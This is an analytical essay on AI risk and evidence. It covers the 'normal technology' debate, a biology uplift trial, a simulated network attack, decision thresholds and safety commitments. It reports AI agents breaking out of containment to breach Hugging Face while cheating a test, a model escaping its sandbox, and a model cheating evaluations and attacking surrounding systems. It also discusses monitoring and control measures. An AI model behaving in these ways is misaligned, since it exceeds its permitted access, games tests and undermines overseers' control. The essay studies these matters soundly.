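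Their measure of consistency can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task has a consistency of 0, though both succeed half the time overall. A company could find out which tasks the consistent agent can do and assign it those, but it would have to check everything the inconsistent agent did.

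Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose while overall reliability improved only slightly. This is good evidence for the gap, although the study came out before the strongest models of autumn 2026, and two of its researchers already had a large stake in the conclusion.

The team calculates safety by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes minor errors, each a quarter as severe, in 4% of tasks. Averaging safety into the overall score would hide rare disasters even further, so the team leaves it out and treats any decline in safety as a separate problem.

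Poor reliability slows adoption, but it offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. Unreliable agents can also cause accidents. Poor reliability is a much stronger reason to doubt that AI will suddenly take over most work than to doubt that it could help an attacker, at least where attempts take little effort and failures don't expose the attacker.

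### Control over deployment

The safety half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capability will probably keep rising. But to gain power, a system also needs access to money, machines or networks, and people can withhold that access. They don't think AI will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, so they expect people to be able to keep control.

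They describe many forms of control between trusting a model's training and having a person approve every action. A company can give an agent only the access its task requires, which security engineers call "least privilege". It can monitor the agent, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They don't recommend human approval of every step, because the reviewer would tend to start approving steps without really checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

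They also expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before giving it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system might pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study with AI's help.

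They want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, it has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work in both cases. They favour controls on dangerous materials and equipment to protect against biological weapons.

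Commercial pressure can also encourage safety. They note that among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo led the market while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. They admit that social media went differently, because researchers could not easily trace harms to the product and regulators were slow to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate. A reader can agree that AI will change most jobs slowly and still doubt that people will keep dangerous systems under control.

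### Harm without wide adoption

The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. One reply to the essay accepts that diffusion will be slow but denies that this keeps people safe, because a catastrophe may depend on a few people or firms rather than on what most of them do. If 10,000 organisations have a powerful system and 9,999 use it cautiously, the adoption figures will look reassuring whatever the last one does.

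The constraints that usually slow the adoption of AI also have less effect on such actors. A criminal group doesn't have to satisfy a medical regulator, protect a brand or redesign a factory. Slow diffusion can even help it, because defences have to spread too. An attacker might start using a new model within days, while a small hospital takes years to replace its software. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and they cite Google's use of language models to test open-source software. That is a good answer for organisations that keep their software up to date, but a weaker one for the hospital.

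An AI company can use its own systems before customers do. It can give an unreleased system large amounts of computing power, access to the company's code and many hours of work with little supervision. If AI is speeding up AI research, the most capable systems will be doing consequential work inside these companies before anyone outside has used them. The gradual testing that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from cautious customers would then come too late to catch an early failure.

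In their essay, they concede that an agent run by an obscure company might escape, copy itself and cause a catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might settle whether it is. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) again made an exception for recursive self-improvement, but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He is probably right about that, but a system could be dangerous without affecting employment.

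The normal technology argument fits mass unemployment and accidents in medicine or transport well, because these require many organisations to rely on AI. The reply fits large cyberattacks and loss of control inside an AI company, because one actor may be enough and the work is mostly digital. Biological attacks and ordinary fraud fall between these two groups. One group of people could be enough for a biological attack, but they would need materials, equipment and practical skill, so controls outside the model could stop them. Criminals can adopt AI quickly for fraud, but the total damage depends on how many of them do. Neither side can draw much about war from the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI.

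### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have tried to observe the step from capability to harm in four main ways, and each leaves a different gap.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Whether access to AI changes how well people do a task | The effect of later models, and on rare, highly skilled users |
| Simulated attack | Whether a system can carry out a long attack when someone tells it to | Whether it would succeed against active defenders, or would attack unprompted |
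| Real incident | That an event can happen outside a test | How often it would happen, and how bad the next one would be |
| Economic data | How widely ordinary firms use AI and what they gain from it | What a few attackers or one AI company could do |

### A biology trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with difficult laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 people could use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged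 the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's main outcome was whether participants finished the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, which was not a significant difference.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the other group. The team also combined the data from all five tasks, in an analysis it had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything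 from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling.

The models had scored well on biology benchmarks, so this is a clear example of test results overstating practical help. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people who had AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

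But the trial was much less informative than the researchers had planned. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. The chance of a non-significant result was 64% if AI doubled the odds and about 95% if it made no difference, so learning only that the result was not significant should lower that person's belief in a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts slightly favoured the internet group, which justifies a somewhat larger drop.

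Even a precise result would have applied only to the models and users in the trial. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived more than halfway through. Later models might make fewer of the errors that held people back, or beginners might still struggle with the physical work. Anyone who finds the trial reassuring about 2026 models has to assume that they help no more than the old ones, while anyone who finds it alarming has to assume that they help much more. The trial provides no evidence for either assumption, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

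The researchers also made the work easier than it would be in a real attack by supplying a working laboratory and splitting the process into separate tasks. But they prohibited outside help and studied beginners, while a dangerous group might recruit an expert. And a small but serious change may not show up in an average. If AI raised the share of people able to cause a disaster from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, a group of 77 would probably include no one who could.

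### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

A chain this long tests reliability as well as skill. An agent that could not recover from mistakes would need a success rate of about 96% on each step to complete all 32 steps 30% of the time. The result counts against the idea that agents are too unreliable to carry out long attacks. But the model made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

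The simulation had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, but on a real network the first failure might alert the security team, who could then block the rest. The designers had also made sure that a route to full control existed, and an attacker cannot assume that a well-run company's network has one.

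The test is good evidence of what the model can do against weakly defended networks, which many organisations have. It provides little evidence of whether the model would attack without being told to, because the institute instructed it to attack.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach provided evidence about what AI models tend to do, as well as what they can do. Fortune's *OpenAI: Our models accidentally compromised Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's account that two of its models broke out of a controlled environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an internal test. METR investigated and concluded in August that the models seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

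The agents got into a real company's live systems with nobody directing the attack, which is stronger evidence of capability than success in a simulation. But Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, passed on the observation that Hugging Face has to run untrusted models and code as part of its business, which gives attackers many more openings than they have at most companies. The known damage was also limited. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached a small set of code repositories and gained permission to change them, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released.

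The breach also showed that agents could cross a boundary in pursuit of a goal when nobody had asked them to, but not how often this would happen. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses, and OpenAI reported that they lacked the safeguards it uses in its public products. Estimating the rate would also require knowing how many similar tests ended without a breach.

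Some observers worried that more capable agents with the same tendency could do far more damage. Lori Trahan, a member of the US Congress, called the incident a "preview of the catastrophic risk" from AI, according to Hashim's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. *A big week for AI denialism*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, described it as the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own, and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

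Sceptical observers place more emphasis on the role of the people in charge. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future objected to inflated claims about the event but agreed that defenders must guard against autonomous systems that exceed their limits. The commentary that Willison shared raised the possibility in its title that the breach was a very bad marketing stunt. That is hard to believe, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

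Big Technology took a middle position. It described a "glimpse" of how AI might come to treat people as obstacles, and asked what would happen if such systems controlled robots as well as websites. But it still considered fears of extinction speculative.

The worried and sceptical readings are more compatible than they look. If better containment would have stopped the agents, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people have useful controls besides alignment. But OpenAI failed to contain a model it was testing for hacking, even though it had strong reasons to do so. So the existence of suitable controls is weak evidence that companies will apply them well under pressure.

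The incident counts more directly against the claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. According to OpenAI, an internal research prototype that it never intended to release was mainly responsible. If Narayanan and Kapoor counted internal testing as a kind of deployment, their advice about limiting access would still apply, but the slow spread of AI through the economy would no longer provide the delay they rely on.

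### Adoption and output

Anyone using economic data has to distinguish access from use. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. An earlier study found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

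Newer figures show rising use and smaller gains in output. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study of software developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was apparently not the main obstacle to producing software that more people wanted.

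These studies are good evidence about jobs because a firm has to use AI before AI can replace its workers. If few firms have reorganised around AI, mass unemployment is unlikely within months, whatever the latest benchmark score. Averages can still hide losses in particular groups. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

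A cyberattack or an escape from a laboratory doesn't depend on firms in the same way, so slow adoption would be nearly as likely if such a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing slow adoption is 70% if a catastrophe will happen within three years and 80% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.875, so someone who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would lower it only to 8.9%.

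The evidence would count for more if it showed why adoption was slow. Regulations, old software or cautious managers may hold firms back without hindering an attacker, but if the systems can't do the work, an attacker may run into the same limits.

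## How much evidence is enough before acting

A person can think a catastrophe is unlikely and still have good reason to prepare for it. Most people who insure their homes don't expect a fire. They could use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a fire is, but to decide whether to buy insurance they also need to know what a fire would cost them and what the policy would pay.

People use "cautious" to describe both beliefs and actions, which causes confusion. A cautious forecaster won't predict a storm on thin evidence, but a cautious captain stays in port if there is a one-in-ten chance of a storm. Similarly, a sceptical observer may think it cautious not to forecast an AI catastrophe, and a worried observer may think it cautious to prepare for one, without contradicting each other.

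### Inductive risk

No amount of evidence makes a scientific claim certain, so anyone who accepts a claim has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but they can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on weaker evidence because a faulty buckle does little harm. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had needed to be that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that.

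Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) showed how it affects research on dioxins, which are industrial pollutants. Too many false positives make dioxins look more harmful than they are and lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry, while too many false negatives lead them to leave the public exposed. In a given experiment, researchers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. To reduce both, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

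Similar choices arise when researchers classify their data. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who had given dioxin to rats for two years. Experts examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who examined them in 1990, at the paper industry's request, could not readily agree and decided by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its rules. The more doubtful growths a pathologist counts as cancer, the more the result protects the public at industry's expense.

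When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, METR had to decide whether to count those attempts as failures, which risks missing a dangerous ability, or as successes, which risks a false alarm.

So few people finished the tasks in the biology trial with 153 novices that the trial was far more likely to miss a true doubling of the odds of success than to raise a false alarm. This imbalance was unintended, and few people would choose it when studying help with making viruses, because that would mean considering needless restrictions much worse than undetected dangers.

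### Should values stay out of the assessment?

Many philosophers would prefer scientists to say how probable a claim is and leave others to decide what to do about it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the example of a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If the scientist instead gives the probability that the vaccine contains no active virus, each can weigh it against what they stand to lose.

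Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted that 98% is the right figure, and so has also judged that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept claims of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. According to *Inductive Risk*, a later paper on the debate, other critics deny that scientists who accept a hypothesis must accept it without qualification.

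Douglas makes a more practical objection. By the time scientists report a result, they have already made many choices about methods and doubtful data that the people who use the result may never hear about. If the scientists don't consider the consequences of their errors, nobody will. Douglas lets values help decide which errors to risk, but not count as evidence, because wanting dioxins to be harmless is no reason to believe that they are.

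For AI, Jeffrey's advice seems right about the final estimate and Douglas's about the choices that lead up to it. METR satisfied both when it published all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained how it had treated the cheating in each. An evaluator who raises an estimate because a catastrophe would be terrible may cause the stakes to be counted twice. Suppose a government has decided to act at a probability of 2%, a threshold that already allows for the size of the catastrophe. If the evidence supports 1% but the evaluator reports 5% to be safe, the government will act when, by its own standard, it shouldn't. Lowering the estimate to avoid alarm can cause the opposite mistake.

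### The action threshold

The probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile follows from its cost and its benefit. Suppose a measure costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. The danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and the measure would avert a share *e* of that loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still expect to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The measure is worth taking when

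C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, so the condition is

p > C / (eL)

If a measure costs 1 and would avert a tenth of a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking once the probability of that loss exceeds 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

| Cost (*C*) | Share averted (*e*) | Loss (*L*) | Worth taking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
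| 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 30% |

People can therefore disagree about whether to act because they estimate any of the four quantities differently. Some sceptics argue that nobody can do useful safety research on a system that doesn't exist yet, which is a claim about *e*. If they are right that a measure would avert only 1% of the loss, they can refuse to pay for it even if they put the danger at 5%.

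The decision to act depends just as much on a measure's downsides. Someone who puts the danger at 20% should take the measure with small downsides and reject the one with downsides 30 times as large, while someone who puts it at 50% should take both. Erdil can therefore agree with Kokotajlo that the risk of an intelligence explosion calls for a sensible plan, and still think it is too early to pause.

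The threshold also depends on who is deciding. A company that pauses bears most of the cost itself, but if its system caused a catastrophe, other people would suffer most of the loss. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of a loss of 1,000, its threshold for the first measure in the table is 10% instead of 1%. Its managers could agree with the public about the danger and still, in their own interest, wait much longer to act.

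### Objections to the calculation

The formula is least useful when the probability is very small. At a threshold of 0.1%, the decision depends on whether the probability is nearer 0.05% or 0.2%, and nobody has the evidence to tell these apart. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They call estimating the probability of catastrophe from AGI "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to check the estimates against (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). They conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates.

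But a government that has no estimate of *p* still has to choose, and doing nothing has the same effect as assuming that *p* is below the threshold. It could use minimax, a rule that needs no probabilities, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule would favour almost any precaution against a catastrophe, however expensive. Jeffrey objected that people who follow it act as though nature were trying to hurt them. He thought it far too cautious as a general policy but reasonable in some situations, and admitted that nobody could say exactly which ones.

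A more promising approach is to look for measures worth taking at any plausible level of risk. The defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as better email filters, would pay for themselves by preventing ordinary fraud, even if no AI catastrophe ever threatened. But such measures may do little against the dangers Christiano describes.

A very large loss can also outweigh every other term in the formula. If *L* is a million, a measure that costs 1 and averts a tenth of the loss is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 100,000. Jeffrey found this reasoning in Plato, where Socrates recommends inquiry because knowledge would be so valuable, even though it may be unattainable. Pascal used it to argue for belief in God. But the same reasoning can support nearly any conclusion. An opponent of a pause could reply that AI might prevent an equally large loss, and that even a tiny chance of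 this outweighs the benefits of the pause.

Worried observers don't generally need to assume a gigantic loss to justify precautions. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and anyone who accepts that estimate already has a strong case for acting. With Thorstad's figure of one in five million, the loss would have to be at least 50 million times the cost of a precaution to justify it. Christiano and Thorstad disagree mainly about the probability, *p*, and assuming a larger loss, *L*, is a poor way to settle that disagreement.

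Precautions have their own risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra safety checks on that model can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A company that pauses might also let a less careful rival take the lead. *e* should therefore be the share of the loss that the measure averts minus the share it adds. If a measure averts 10% and adds 4%, the net share is 6%, and the threshold in the first example rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If a measure adds more loss than it averts, no probability of danger would justify it.

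### The price of waiting

People need time to design a response, agree on it and put it into effect. Meanwhile AI systems improve. If capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *T* months, then by the time it takes effect, capability has grown by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, and a response takes twelve months to take effect, task length will have grown eightfold by then. Systems that could complete 16-hour tasks when work on the response began would be followed by systems that could complete 128-hour tasks, which is more than three working weeks. If the doubling takes seven months, task length grows only about 3.3 times. An eightfold increase may give a system abilities that nobody planned for, though it doesn't make the system eight times as dangerous.

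In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, and on 1 September it placed Astra at the next level, "Critical". If a government had started writing a law in response to the first model and taken a year to finish it, the law would have arrived five months after OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical".

Waiting also has advantages, because people may learn that the danger isn't real and save the cost of responding. Suppose the danger has a probability of 2%, and consider the measure that costs 1 and averts a tenth of a loss of 1,000. Acting now brings an average gain of 0.02 × 100 − 1, or 1. If a year of research would settle whether the danger is real, and the measure would still work as well after that year, people could wait and pay only if the danger is real. The average gain would then be 0.02 × (100 − 1), or 1.98, almost twice the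 gain from acting now.

But if the measure would avert only half as much after a year, the average gain from waiting is 0.02 × (50 − 1), or 0.98, and acting now is slightly better. The measure could lose effectiveness because the systems have outgrown it, or because the harm has already happened. In general, waiting is better when

C(1 − p) > p(e₁ − e₂)L

where *e*₁ is the share averted by acting now and *e*₂ the share averted by acting later. The left side is the average saving from not paying for a false alarm, and the right side is the average loss from responding late.

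The case for waiting weakens quickly as the danger becomes more probable. At a probability of 20%, acting now gains 19, while waiting gains 19.8 at best and 9.8 if the measure loses half its effect. Waiting therefore adds at most 0.8 and risks losing 9.2. Even this comparison favors waiting, because it assumes that a year of research settles the question completely, which rarely happens.

### The evidence dilemma

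The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts for policymakers, calls the choice of when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are becoming more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Entrenchment makes early action riskier than it first appears, since a bad law can do harm for years and make it harder to pass a better one.

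Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" worry more about acting too early. Casper and colleagues collect several statements of this view. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep the existing rules until they understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

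The best argument for this position is that a government is likely to choose a poor measure if it doesn't understand the danger, and that measure may have a high *C* and a very low *e*. Asking about marginal risk is also sensible, because a rule that blocks information anyone can find with a search engine averts almost no harm.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers study effects they can measure easily, and a new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect dangers that are hidden, hard to measure or new.

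Casper and colleagues compare demands for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can make such demands in bad faith, but it does little to prove the demands wrong about AI. By the 1960s the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophe does not exist yet. They also found that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not list. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't refute the researchers' argument.

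Their strongest point depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. Lack of knowledge can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels supply some of the missing knowledge.

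Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures for AI. Developers would register advanced systems, commission independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. Without such rules, a company has a reason not to write down its worries, because a court might later use the documents against it. Waiting for evidence before adopting the rules would therefore leave some of that evidence unrecorded.

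Casper and colleagues say registration would require only a little unwanted paperwork, which is plausible. Fuller documentation could be a greater burden. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's report by saying that the details would help other companies go faster. The fifteen measures partly allow for this by giving the public redacted documents and the authorities complete ones, but that works only if the authorities can keep the complete ones secret. Opponents also fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information collected persuaded people that stricter rules were necessary.

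The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The seventeen researchers also called for evaluations and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that the seventeen gave regulators no particular role in either. The remaining dispute is largely over whether governments should compel companies to provide the evidence.

### Showing danger and ruling it out

The burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. If critics have to show that a system is dangerous, its developer can carry on until they do, whereas a developer that has to rule danger out must hold back until it can. Neither rule makes sense if it requires absolute certainty. Under the action threshold, a developer has ruled out a danger well enough when the danger's probability is below *C*/(*eL*).

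Ruling out danger usually takes much more testing than showing it. One break-in proves that a system can break in. If a system misbehaves in a share *r* of tests, the chance that it behaves well in all *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)^*n*. After 300 tests without a problem, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. They need about 3,000 to say the same of 0.1%. The space shuttle Challenger, one of the examples Casper and colleagues use, had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. By this calculation, nine successes could not exclude a failure rate as high as 28%.

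OpenAI gave an unusually clear example of the second burden. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) concluded from preliminary tests that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent for risky actions.

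The positive evidence came later. By 1 September, OpenAI had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, escape its protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. Astra had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. If OpenAI had waited for proof of danger, it might have used the old controls for another 25 days. In this case the early alarm was correct and caused fairly little disruption, since the pause covered only part of the work. But a developer could say "cannot rule out" about many models, and one correct alarm doesn't show how many false ones this standard would produce.

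Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, it had to show that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, the company also relies on software that screens requests and monitors accounts. In another set of tests, models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but whether it rules out a low rate of attacks depends on the number of tests. For example, no attempts in 50 tests would be compatible with a rate of nearly 6%.

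OpenAI judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. An outside reviewer can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a weak survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. If METR had only had the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

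But METR agreed that the risk was very low, and this conclusion was right even though the argument for it was poor. METR's own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

The review would give Anthropic no reason to have acted differently if critics had to show danger, but if Anthropic had to rule danger out, its report did not do so. Part of the missing evidence came from several months of public use. That was harmless with Opus 4.6, but it would be a reckless way to test a model that might be dangerous. The lack of public reports would also be much less reassuring about a system that a company used only internally.

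### Commitments to act at a stated capability

A developer or government can also decide in advance what it will do when AI systems reach a stated level of capability. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the framework's Critical level. Such a commitment lets people agree on a response even if they disagree about when it will be needed. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away gives up little by promising to act when it appears, and someone who worries it could appear next year gets a plan that is ready if it does.

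The commitment also makes waiting less risky, if the trigger comes early enough. If safeguards take twelve months to prepare and capability doubles every four months, the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. A company that starts preparing only when a model reaches the dangerous level has to either stop work for a year or go ahead without the safeguards.

Stating a threshold is easier than deciding when a company has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration was a factor of two, and in August its private estimate was just below that. When a measurement is this uncertain, a company can honestly conclude either that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, and the second conclusion is much more convenient. The commitment would be firmer if the company stated in advance who would make the measurement and what would happen if the result was unclear.

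A company can also change the commitment itself. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company pauses while equally capable rivals continue, the pause may avert little of the danger, so *e* is low and the threshold for pausing is high. But Anthropic could have foreseen strong competition when it made the original promise, and a pause was always most likely to be needed when competition was intense.

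Voluntary commitments can still affect what companies do. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, held back a larger training run until 28 August and delayed parts of Astra's release. But these delays lasted only weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end them. They also followed an embarrassing incident, so the framework may not have been the only cause. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued, which is the case that Anthropic's new policy excludes. Anyone who had counted on Anthropic's old pledge for protection should have become more worried when the company dropped it, unless they already expected it to fail.

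## The habits of thought each side attributes to the other

When two people have the same evidence and only one wants to act on it, each may suspect the other of thinking badly. Worried observers complain that sceptics keep announcing limits that AI systems then exceed. Sceptics say the worried talk mostly to each other and pass off guesses as calculations. Someone with a bad habit of thought can still reach the right conclusion, so even an accurate criticism may not change the estimate of danger by much.

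### The exchange between Alexander and Pinker

Many of these charges came up in a public quarrel between Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Pinker, who has doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs, and thought people should bet on checkable predictions rather than on who wins over an audience.

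Pinker does take some dangers seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that nobody properly controls. He objects to scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity. Alexander's reply quotes part of his case, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* summarises more of it:

1. Intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate, and it is limited by what a system can learn from observation and experiment.
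2. Doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.
3. They assume a system that obsessively pursues one goal. In the best-known example, a "paperclip maximiser" sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips.
4. Visions of doom do nothing to reduce the real dangers. Careful safety engineering does, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

OpenAI's agents showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone when they breached Hugging Face, which fits Pinker's view. But they broke in because it helped them with a test, so a system pursuing a single goal can do harm without any wish to dominate. Pinker and Alexander largely agree on safety engineering. Both want better safety research, but Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

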